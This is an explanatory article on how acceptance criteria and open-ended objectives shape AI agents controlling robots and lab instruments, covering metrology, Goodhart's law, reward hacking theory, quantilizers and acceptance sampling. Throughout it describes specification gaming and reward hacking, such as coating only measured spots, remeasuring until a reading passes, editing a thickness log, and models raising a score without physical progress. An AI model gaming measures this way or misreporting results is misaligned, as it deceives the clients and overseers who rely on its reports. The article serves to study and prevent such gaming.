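# Measurable Acceptance Criteria and Open-Ended Objectives for AI Agents in Physical Tasks

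## What a physical task specification says and leaves out

An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes a series of actions to perform a task. Some agents work only with text and software. Others act on physical equipment, for example by moving a robot arm, steering a walking robot through a building, or setting the voltages on a laboratory instrument and reading the results. People can describe a task to such an agent in two broad ways. An open-ended objective gives a direction or a wish ("as even as possible", "improve the yield") without defining when the task is done. An acceptance criterion is a test, stated before the work starts, that uses measurements to determine whether the client accepts the result. The choice between them may affect when the agent stops, what it reports, and whether it satisfies the measure without doing the task.

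### What agents can now do with robots and instruments

Robots' abilities vary greatly with the kind of work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of autonomous robots for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots were navigating commercially, to deliver food and inspect underwater pipes, while most handling and assembly remained in the lab. The main exception is warehouse picking, which roboticists interviewed for the survey said was more than 99% reliable. Household work is much less reliable. The company Physical Intelligence reports 75% success at folding jeans.

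Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, can also control robots, but how well they do so depends heavily on the controls they are given. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models for the AI company Anthropic. The best model completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks when it had to direct every movement of a simulated arm itself. Models did far better when they could supervise a policy, a separate neural network already trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm motions.

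These models handle computer-controlled instruments better than robotic limbs. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 37 real physics experiments as virtual instruments in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* and ran ten agent configurations on them. The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for operating the instruments and taking data, but only 28–46% of the criteria for analysing the data. The best of the ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since run real equipment. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of electrical measurements on graphene devices in a cryostat (a refrigerator for very low temperatures). In a blinded trial, the agent's conclusions matched an expert's sealed conclusions on both devices, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Much laboratory work still needs hands, including pouring,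 pipetting and connecting apparatus (*Embodied Science Agents*, 2026).

### The parts of a specification

Take an invented example, a machine that sprays a protective coating onto metal plates. The client could give the agent that runs the machine this instruction:

> Coat the plates as evenly as possible.

Or this one:

> Reach a coating thickness of 50 ± 2 µm at nine marked points on three consecutive plates. Use at most 12 plates. If you cannot do this, report the shortfall.

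A micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre. The numerical instruction has six parts, and the open-ended one leaves the agent to decide nearly all of them.

| Part | Numerical instruction | "As evenly as possible" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity measured | Thickness at nine marked points | The agent decides what "even" means |
| Target | 50 µm | None; a bare plate is perfectly even |
| Tolerance | 48 to 52 µm | None |
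| Measuring procedure | The points, but not the gauge or the moment | None |
| Sample limit | 12 plates | None |
| Stopping and reporting | Stop after three good plates in a row, or at 12 and report the shortfall | None |

Even the numerical version has gaps, starting with the quantity to be measured, which metrologists call the measurand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* explains that the official definition now reads "quantity intended to be measured" because the analyst has to think clearly about what that quantity is and state it. The gauge may measure a different one. In an example from JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, an entry in that official vocabulary, a steel rod's length at 23 °C differs from its length at the specified 20 °C. Similarly, many coatings shrink as they dry, and the client in the coating example never mentioned drying, so an agent that measures wet plates could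 truthfully report 50 µm and deliver a much thinner coating. A better gauge does not remove the doubt that comes from the finite detail in a definition, which the glossary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, calls definitional uncertainty.

The tolerance also needs a decision rule, which is the agreed way to get from a measured value and its uncertainty to a verdict. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body, treats a specification as a requirement on the true value of a quantity, which nobody can observe directly. If the gauge is accurate to about 1 µm, a reading of 51.5 µm might come from a spot that is really 52.5 µm thick. The client could accept every reading from 48 to 52 µm, or only those from 49 to 51 µm. The wider range passes more spots that are out of tolerance but rejects fewer good ones. The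 standard guidance from ISO/IEC (2012) covers an item with a single measurable property. The coating test combines 27 readings, so the client should also state that all 27 have to pass.

Who measures also matters. According to JCGM's *2.1 measurement*, a measurement presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated system. If the coating agent operates the gauge, it produces both the coated plates and the evidence about them.

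The sample limit and the stopping rule are looser than they look. Twelve plates contain ten runs of three in a row, and the agent may stop at the first run that passes. There is also no minimum number of plates, so an agent could coat two, miss the target on both, and report a shortfall. Gomez and colleagues encountered a similar problem in practice when they asked their agent to look for superconductivity in a device that an expert already knew to superconduct. In one session, the agent searched part of the accessible range, found nothing, and concluded that the device does not superconduct. The researchers then added a suggestion to the agent's protocol that it search the whole accessible range before drawing any negative conclusion.

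### Several differences at once

Suppose the agent with the numerical instruction stops after seven plates and the agent with the open-ended one goes on to forty. The tolerance may not be the reason, because the instructions also differ in other ways. The first agent had a budget that would have stopped it by plate 12 even if it had ignored the tolerance. It had a named measure, so it used no plates working out what "even" means. It also had permission to fail: an agent that reports a shortfall has still followed the numerical instruction, whereas "as evenly as possible" doesn't define failure or success. If the first agent reports its results more honestly, the permission to fail could be the whole reason.

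To find out which part matters, an experimenter would have to add the parts separately. For example, "As evenly as possible, using at most 12 plates" adds only the budget. A stopping point, a measure, a budget and a permitted failure can each be present or absent, which gives 16 possible instructions, and each one needs repeated trials.

Experiments on real equipment rarely isolate the effect of each item in a specification. Gomez and colleagues compared their full system with one that lacked measurement recipes, reference papers and rules of evidence. In the reduced system, both models they tested made claims without collecting enough data to support them. Because all three items were removed together, it is unclear which would have prevented this. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design to study a narrower question. They tested every combination of two kinds of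 feedback and two instructions in simulated optical experiments, keeping the available actions and the budget fixed.

Actual task descriptions also fall between measurable criteria and open-ended objectives. Gomez and colleagues wrote briefs with goals and banned operations. The agent chose its own measurements but had to state its answer at one of five fixed confidence levels, from "decisive" to "uninformative". Rivière and Denain wanted over 99% reliability for picking, but for laundry they wanted folding that an average person would find satisfactory.

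### What changes when the task is physical

A programmer can run a software test a thousand times and restore the starting state after each run. Cai and colleagues list the difficulties a laboratory adds: instruments keep their state from one run to the next, readings drift and are noisy, and a wrong command can damage the sample or the hardware. On the coating line, the nozzle might clog a little with every plate, so plate 12 would not be coated under the same conditions as plate 1. The gauge gives a slightly different number each time it touches the same spot, so an agent could remeasure a point that reads 52.3 until it reads 51.9.

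Trials are also slow. Gomez and colleagues compared sessions on their four-layer graphene device that each took between 3.9 and 14 hours of active time, so they had only one or two sessions per model and condition. They got 300 trials of a related task only by asking models to design a measurement without anyone running it. Berman and colleagues also could not run many trials on their real robot, because real-world trials have to run one after another. Small numbers of trials are normal in this field, so a single surprising run can dominate a result.

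A constraint is a limit that must hold, as opposed to a quantity the agent may trade against others. Constraints are usually set because some actions cannot be undone. Gomez and colleagues built voltage limits into the control software, so that an out-of-range setting raises an error before any hardware moves. On one device, a leakage current began to rise faster than the voltage while the voltage was still within the limits. The written limits did not specify whether it was safe to continue, and the agent stopped and waited 11.4 hours until the operator ruled the leakage acceptable.

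Side effects are harder, since a specification usually doesn't mention them. Berman and colleagues told models to steer a four-legged robot to within a metre of a table marked with a blue X. One model saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass, but the researchers stopped it in time. On another office walk, the robot caught its leg in a small bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. These were errors of perception, not decisions to accept damage in order to reach the table. Still, checking whether the robot is within a metre of the table would not detect a broken door or a dragged bin. In the coating shop, the equivalent side effects are solvent vapour, spray on the floor and a worn-out nozzle, none of which the thickness gauge measures.

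In the same trials, models most often failed by stopping short of the metre. They had a clear numerical pass mark but no reliable way to tell whether they had met it.

### Proxies and specification gaming

The client wants the whole plate protected. The nine readings are a proxy, or measurable substitute, for that goal. The proxy is reasonable as long as the machine sprays the whole plate in the ordinary way, because a coating that is 50 µm thick at nine scattered points is probably about as thick between them. But an agent that knows where the points are could build up nine small patches to 50 µm and leave the rest thin or bare, so that all 27 readings pass and the plates still rust.

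In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their main physical example is a robot that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. They note that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily leave one of these out. The coating client could close the nine-patch loophole by choosing the points after the agent has finished, but might then discover another loophole.

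*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a working definition of specification gaming as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation. An agent that sprays badly and gets bad readings has simply failed. If an agent writes down 50 µm without measuring, it has made an unsupported claim, which is a report of success that an independent measurement does not confirm. The nine-patch agent, by contrast, may have reported every reading truthfully.

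Some cases fall in between. The agent might turn each plate so that the marked points lie under the steadiest part of the spray. Whether that is good engineering or gaming depends on how the rest of the plate turns out. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other, and they say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds.

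An open-ended objective has the same problem, because the agent still needs a proxy to judge its progress. An agent told to coat a surface "as evenly as possible" might use the spread between a few readings, and a very thin coat does well on that measure. Unlike a written acceptance criterion, this proxy is one the client never saw beforehand. A proxy that works when an agent makes an ordinary effort can also fail when the agent maximises it.

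### Rewards in training and instructions to a trained model

The Lego robot learned by reinforcement learning, without reading a request to stack anything. In reinforcement learning, a program computes a number, called the reward, from what the robot does, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's controller so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Gaming in this setting is called reward hacking, a term that *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* also uses.

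An instruction, unlike a reward used in training, leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged. How the model responds to "as evenly as possible" depends on its earlier training, and it may well stop after one decent plate, as a person might. A reward for evenness, by contrast, keeps pushing the controller towards more evenness for as long as training runs. So an experiment in which a robot exploits its reward is weak evidence about how a language model will respond to a similar sentence, and vice versa.

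A vague instruction could also become a precise number for an algorithm to maximise. In some of the tests by Berman and colleagues, a language model received a task and then trained a controller for it, which included writing the reward function. Many current robots learn without a reward. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household robot challenges explains that a person operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. With this method, any pass mark comes from whoever tests the robot afterwards.

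The experiment by Xu and colleagues helps to separate the two because it prompted existing language models without training them on the score. After every decision, they compared the score the model could see with a physical result they withheld from it. When the model received only the score, 23.6–39.0% of decisions raised the score without improving the physical result. When it also received readings of which physical conditions were still unmet, the figure fell to 0.9–1.9%. A model can evidently raise a measure without advancing the task even if it was never trained on that measure, at least in simulation. It is less clear how much of this is gaming, since a model that sees only a score can also take a useless step by mistake.

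## Theory: maximising a measure compared with reaching a threshold

Theorists in statistics, economics and reinforcement learning have worked out when a proxy that works well under ordinary effort fails when it is maximised. Their work shows which failures a threshold could prevent, though very little of it concerns robots.

### Taking the best score or the first good one

Take an agent that can try many recipes for a coating. Each recipe has a true value V to the client and a score M that the agent can see. The score is the true value plus an error E:

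M = V + E

Suppose the true value V and the error E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A recipe chosen at random then has an expected true value of 0. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true value. A recipe that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5.

Suppose one agent tests 100 recipes and keeps the one with the highest score. That score averages about 3.55, and the recipe's expected true value is about 1.77. Another agent takes the first recipe that scores above 1. Its recipe has an average score of 1.83 and an expected true value of 0.92. The maximising agent finds a much better recipe on average, but it runs 100 tests, while the threshold agent needs only about four on average. If the maximising agent were limited to four tests, its recipe would have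 an expected true value of 0.73, which is lower than the threshold agent's.

Now suppose the gauge is usually fine and sometimes badly wrong. The Cauchy distribution describes errors of this kind. Half of them are smaller than 1 in size, but about 6% are larger than 10, which for practical purposes never happens with a standard normal error. The best of 100 recipes now typically scores around 46, and almost all of that is error. The expected true values are:

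| How the agent chooses | Normal error | Cauchy error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blindly | 0 | 0 |
| First recipe scoring above 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| First recipe scoring between 1 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Best of 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |

The table follows from a property of the normal distribution. If the true value V is standard normal and independent of the error E, and the score M = V + E has density p, then a recipe with score m has an expected true value of −p′(m)/p(m). The average true value of recipes scoring above a threshold c is p(c)/P(M > c). With normal error, the expected true value is m/2, so it always rises with the score. With Cauchy error, it rises to about 0.75 at a score near 2.5 and then falls towards zero, roughly as 2/m.

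So the threshold has to be modest. With Cauchy error, an agent that requires a score above 10 gets an expected true value of only 0.10, not much better than the maximiser. An upper limit also helps. Rejecting scores above 4 leaves the expected true value almost unchanged when the error is normal and raises it by 0.10 when the error is Cauchy, since a score of 46 comes more from gauge error than from the quality of the recipe.

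El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved more generally that whether heavy optimisation of a measure backfires depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak effect, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. The Cauchy example shows the weak effect, because the winning recipe is about as good as one chosen blindly. Optimisation generally does harm only when the discrepancy is related to the goal, as it is when a recipe scores well by neglecting everything between the measured points. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to such cases by dropping the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent.

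The example makes the threshold look better by assuming that the agent finds recipes in random order, so that the one it accepts is a typical passing recipe. An agent that looks for the quickest way to score above 1 might start with the recipes that distort the gauge's reading.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It models the pressure on a measure as a threshold c, where a regulator allows only states of the world in which the measure is at least c. A lenient pass mark is a low c, and maximising raises c as far as possible, so the two differ only in degree in this model.

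The example with normal errors shows regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. Every measure has this problem unless it is exact. This is the mildest variant, since more selection still brings more value. One critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because an agent can use Bayes' rule to estimate the true value from the score. With normal errors, this correction halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. With Cauchy errors, it would lead the agent to choose a recipe that scores about 2.5.

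In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the instrument was designed for. On the coating line, thickness might track protection well up to 60 µm, after which the film starts to crack. A threshold helps most with this form of Goodhart, provided it lies inside the range where somebody has checked the relationship. An agent that stops at 50 µm never reaches the thickness at which the film cracks, but a maximiser probably does. *Embedded Agency* notes that such changes often come with little or no warning.

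Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure or on something that links it to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises them without improving learning. A less obvious example is a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they change the wind. A pass mark does little to prevent direct manipulation of a measure. If the coating agent can edit the thickness log, it can enter 50 µm as easily as any other number, and it may be more likely to do so when the pass mark is hard to reach honestly.

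Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. A fixed order for 500 dead cobras would have limited the breeding without stopping it.

### Proxies that are safe to maximise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a client can safely let an agent maximise a proxy without limit. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies (complete rules for how an agent acts) in the opposite order to the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

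Their simplest example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

In general, if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all as equal. Skalse and colleagues also found that considering only policies close to the best possible proxy score doesn't help, however wide or narrow the margin. An acceptance criterion of "anything within 5% of the best" therefore doesn't avoid this problem, although it sounds like a safe relaxation of "the best".

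A pass mark is itself a hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues show this with a true reward shaped like a smooth hump and a proxy that is a flat step. Suppose a coated plate is worth 1 at a thickness of 50 µm, 0.61 at 52 µm and 0.32 at 53 µm, and the pass mark is 50 ± 2 µm. An agent that always delivers 52 µm passes every time, with plates worth 0.61 each. An agent that delivers 50 µm half the time and 53 µm the other half passes only half the time, but its plates are worth 0.66 on average. The client should therefore prefer the second agent, even though the first has a higher pass rate.

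Few clients would call the steady 52 µm a hack, but the definition counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely training or search is to reach the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict, and they note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also found that if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. In practice, they advise limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or no longer using maximised rewards. An acceptance criterion with a sample limit is a crude way to limit the optimisation.

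### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues judged unhackability too restrictive to be useful. Their *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, which could be what a competent operator already does. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy meets, and elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. In the coating shop, an agent would be reward hacking if its plates gave better readings than the operator's but less protection.

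Later work has looked for guarantees under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under the conditions of one of its theorems, a proxy corrected by feedback cannot be hackable in this sense. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how bad things could be if all anyone knows about the true reward is its correlation with the proxy. For any policy that stays within the situations the reference policy can reach, they prove that

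gain in true reward ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here r is the correlation and P is the policy's average proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference. The gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. In the formula, a higher proxy score increases the gain, and behaviour further from the reference reduces it.

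In the coating example with normal errors, the correlation is 0.71 if the reference policy is to choose a recipe blindly. The bound then guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 from taking the first recipe that scores above 1, but allows a loss of up to 2.86 from taking the highest-scoring of 100. The actual gains were 0.92 and 1.77 respectively, because independent normal errors are far from the worst case. But a client who knows only the correlation can't rule out the worst case, so the threshold is safer for that client. This again holds only for a lenient threshold, since at a score of 2 the bound already allows a loss of up to 0.71.

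I give this argument more weight than the one from Cauchy errors, because a client can estimate a correlation from past plates but rarely knows the shape of the error distribution's tail.

The theory assumes a finite variance, so it doesn't cover the Cauchy example. Liu and colleagues also developed a training method based on their worst case. In five simulated environments, it achieved better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalises an agent for departing from the reference policy.

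### What the measure leaves out

Even an accurate score can cause trouble if it covers only part of what the client wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that changes a world with several attributes, all of which matter to a person. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum.

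That need not do serious harm if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the person's welfare ends up below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. This is typical when each further gain in an attribute is worth less to the person or requires giving up more of the others.

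Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 0 and the other two at 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. Its objective counts only revenue and engagement. As it raises them, total utility rises until all four attributes equal 5 and the total is 20, the most the constraint allows. If it continues, revenue and engagement reach 7.1, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total returns to 14.1.

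A pass mark of 5 for revenue and 5 for engagement would stop the system at exactly the right moment, but only because the system gave up no more diversity and well-being than it had to. The pass mark allows the system to preserve those two attributes but does not require it to. A state with revenue and engagement at 5 and diversity and well-being at zero also passes, although its total of 10 is lower than the maximiser's.

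Economists had met the same problem with employees. In a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured results. If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others, a larger bonus leads the employee to put less effort into the unmeasured tasks. Teachers are the standard example, since a bonus for test scores can lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best contract may have no bonus, provided employees are willing to do some work for a fixed wage.

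An AI agent draws no wage and may not mind effort, so the model applies only in part. The supply of plates, machine hours and trials is still limited. If the agent is rewarded for evenness without limit, any hour it spends cleaning plates before spraying is an hour it can't spend improving evenness. With a pass mark, extra evenness earns no further reward once the plates pass, so the agent can use the remaining time for cleaning, though it has no reason to unless the client asks. Until the plates pass, its incentive to favour the measured task is at least as strong as under an unlimited reward.

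Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two fixes. In the first, the robot holds the unmentioned attributes constant, so a gain in the objective is a real gain. However, nobody has a reliable way to make a robot do this for a long and unknown list of attributes. In the second, the person keeps revising the objective, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works over small steps if the robot wastes nothing. If the robot may waste resources freely, the safest course in their model is to switch it off at once.

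*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and finds that a proxy can still have a catastrophic optimum under some conditions.

### Agents that do not maximise

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word satisficing for aiming at a good enough outcome, as the threshold agent in the coating example does. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard version, in which an agent explores until it finds an action whose value exceeds an aspiration level, then sticks with that action.

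A satisficer needs a level it can reach. In simulations of one satisficing rule, *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration does not settle when the level is too high. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes Simon's solution, which was to lower the aspiration level when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise it when they are easy to find. That makes sense for a manager setting personal goals, but a coating agent that relaxed ± 2 µm to ± 4 µm without saying so would be changing its own acceptance criterion. The specification therefore needs a sample limit and an instruction to report any shortfall.

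Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, for example the actions a person would be likely to take. The agent ranks these by expected score and picks one at random from a top fraction, weighted by how likely each action is in the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

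The guarantee follows in one step. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. So if every action has some hidden cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose one ordinary recipe in a thousand ruins a $5,000 nozzle. Choosing an ordinary recipe at random then costs $5 on average in ruined nozzles. A 0.1-quantilizer costs at most $50 on average, even if the ruinous recipes all score very highly, whereas a maximiser might choose a ruinous recipe every time. Taylor also showed that no other strategy gets a better expected score under the same limit on cost.

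Limiting how many options an agent can sample gives similar protection. If an agent draws 12 recipes at random from the ordinary ones and keeps the best, no recipe is more than 12 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 12 times that of a single draw. This bound doesn't hold if the agent designs the 12 recipes itself.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot's proxy reward measured how far it leaned forward, while its true reward measured how long it stayed up and how far it travelled. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations earned more true reward than the maximiser. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly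 beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Each method had only five training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

The guarantee has limits that matter for physical work. Carey shows that it depends on the proxy not understating the true reward by more than a fixed amount. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound gives a possible reason, since an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of 12 decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹² times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but then somebody has to supply a sensible distribution of plans.

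In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) have the client name several quantities and a set of acceptable combinations of their expected totals, which they call an aspiration set. The agent has no quantity to maximise. One of their examples is to buy 10 pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each.

Before it starts, the agent uses a model of its environment to estimate which expected totals it can achieve from each situation. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and gives each possible next situation its own aspiration set, so that the sets average out to lie within the original one. With a single quantity, the agent can pick any action, and if that action would take the expected total too high, it mixes in another that lowers the total. Dima and colleagues prove that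 the agent always meets the aspiration if it was achievable at the start.

A target set in expectation can be met even when every individual result fails. For example, a machine that coats half its plates to 46 µm and half to 54 µm has an expected thickness of 50 µm, but every plate is out of tolerance. The client can avoid this by setting targets for the probabilities of events, such as at least a 95% chance that all three plates pass and at most a 1% chance that the nozzle breaks. The agent also needs an accurate model of its environment, which a laboratory may not have. Dima and colleagues tested part of the algorithm on randomly generated decision trees, so its value on real equipment is still unknown.

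### Objections to thresholds

A plain satisficer has no preference among plans that pass, so it is indifferent between a harmful plan and a harmless one if both reach 50 µm. MIRI describes an extreme case in which a satisficer builds a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. Quantilizers partly address this problem, because they are still fairly unlikely to choose a plan that is rare among ordinary plans.

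Many actions can meet the aspiration, so Dima and colleagues let the agent favour those that stay close to a default policy, or those that avoid situations in which a failure could make the environment very unpredictable. They advise against simply minimising any such safety score, because it is also a proxy, and recommend a random choice weighted towards the safer actions. A client can also state constraints, which constrained reinforcement learning builds into training. All these methods need information that the pass mark does not contain, such as what ordinary behaviour looks like or which side effects matter.

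Making agents optimise less strongly also reduces their performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that this safeguard is worth the lost performance, because it restricts all their planning and execution. The coating example supports this when the errors are well behaved, since the threshold agent gets 0.92 and the maximiser gets 1.77. However, a client who needs 50 ± 2 µm may have no use for anything better, in which case the lower score does not matter to them.

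Another objection is that an agent given a threshold can still end up maximising its confidence that the threshold has been met. An agent told to make as sure as possible that the plates pass will never finish, because it can always measure again and raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%. It might also coat more and more plates in search of a safer recipe. The remedy is to set a threshold for confidence too, such as 95%, and to limit the number of measurements. That limit also curbs re-measuring a point until it passes.

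The hardest objection to answer is that a threshold may be set on the wrong quantity. If the client needs a coating that sticks but the criterion covers only thickness, plates at 50 µm can peel just as badly as plates at 70 µm. Stopping early limits how much the agent sacrifices to thickness, but adhesion still goes untested. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to revise the objective, and a sample limit gives the client a natural time to do so. The agent has to stop and report after 12 plates, and someone can then test adhesion by trying to scratch the coating off.

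## Statistics: what tolerances and limited trials can certify

Suppose the coating agent reports three good plates in a row and stops. The client wants to know how often the machine will coat a plate well from now on. Three successes are weak evidence of that rate, and weaker still if the gauge is imprecise or the agent had many chances to get three in a row.

### Confidence from a few trials

If every plate has the same probability p of coming out good, independently of the others, then all three come out good with probability p³. The lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. Setting p³ = 0.025 gives p = 0.29, so a machine that spoils about seven plates in ten could have produced the perfect score.

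When all n trials succeed, the lower limit on the success rate is 0.025 to the power 1/n. It rises slowly with n, from 69% for ten trials to 74% for twelve. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials.

A client who needs a particular reliability can work backwards. To show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the client needs a run of successes that a machine with only 95% reliability would rarely achieve. Only an overestimate would hurt this client, so the whole 5% can go on that side:

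0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

That means 59 plates without a failure. If one fails, the client needs 93 in total. The 99% reliability that Rivière and Denain wanted for warehouse picking would take 299 picks without a failure.

Few robot experiments come close to these numbers. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, used ten trials for each method and task. It reports confidence intervals of 0.72 to 1.00 for ten successes in ten and 0.24 to 0.76 for five in ten. The paper uses Wilson's formula, an approximation that puts the lower limit for ten in ten slightly above the 0.69 given earlier. The difference is much larger for three successes in three trials, where Wilson's formula gives a lower limit of 0.44 and the earlier method gives 0.29. A client with very few trials should therefore ask which formula produced the interval.

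All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. A policy with a true success rate of 65% would fail eight runs in a row only about twice in 10,000 tries, so the change in the lab is a far better explanation than bad luck. Similarly, on the coating line, 59 good plates from a new nozzle are weak evidence about plate 500, when the nozzle may be worn.

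People also have to agree on which trials succeeded. Three of the same researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success. They recommend writing detailed success criteria beforehand and having someone other than the writer judge the runs, because that person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

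### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers often have to judge a whole batch from a few items. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes how the US military tested bullets during the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them all untested could have been disastrous in battle. The coating client likewise can't test the adhesion of every plate, because a scratch test ruins the plate.

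The simplest plan has two numbers. The tester draws n items at random from the batch and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. If a fraction f of a large batch is defective, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] · fᵈ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this probability against f. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that samples 52 items and allows at most 3 defectives. The table compares it with a three-plate test and a 59-plate test that allow no defectives.

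| Defective share of the batch | 3 tested, 0 allowed | 52 tested, 3 allowed | 59 tested, 0 allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97% accepted | 99.8% accepted | 55% accepted |
| 3% | 91% | 93% | 17% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 5% |
| 10% | 73% | 22% | 0.2% |

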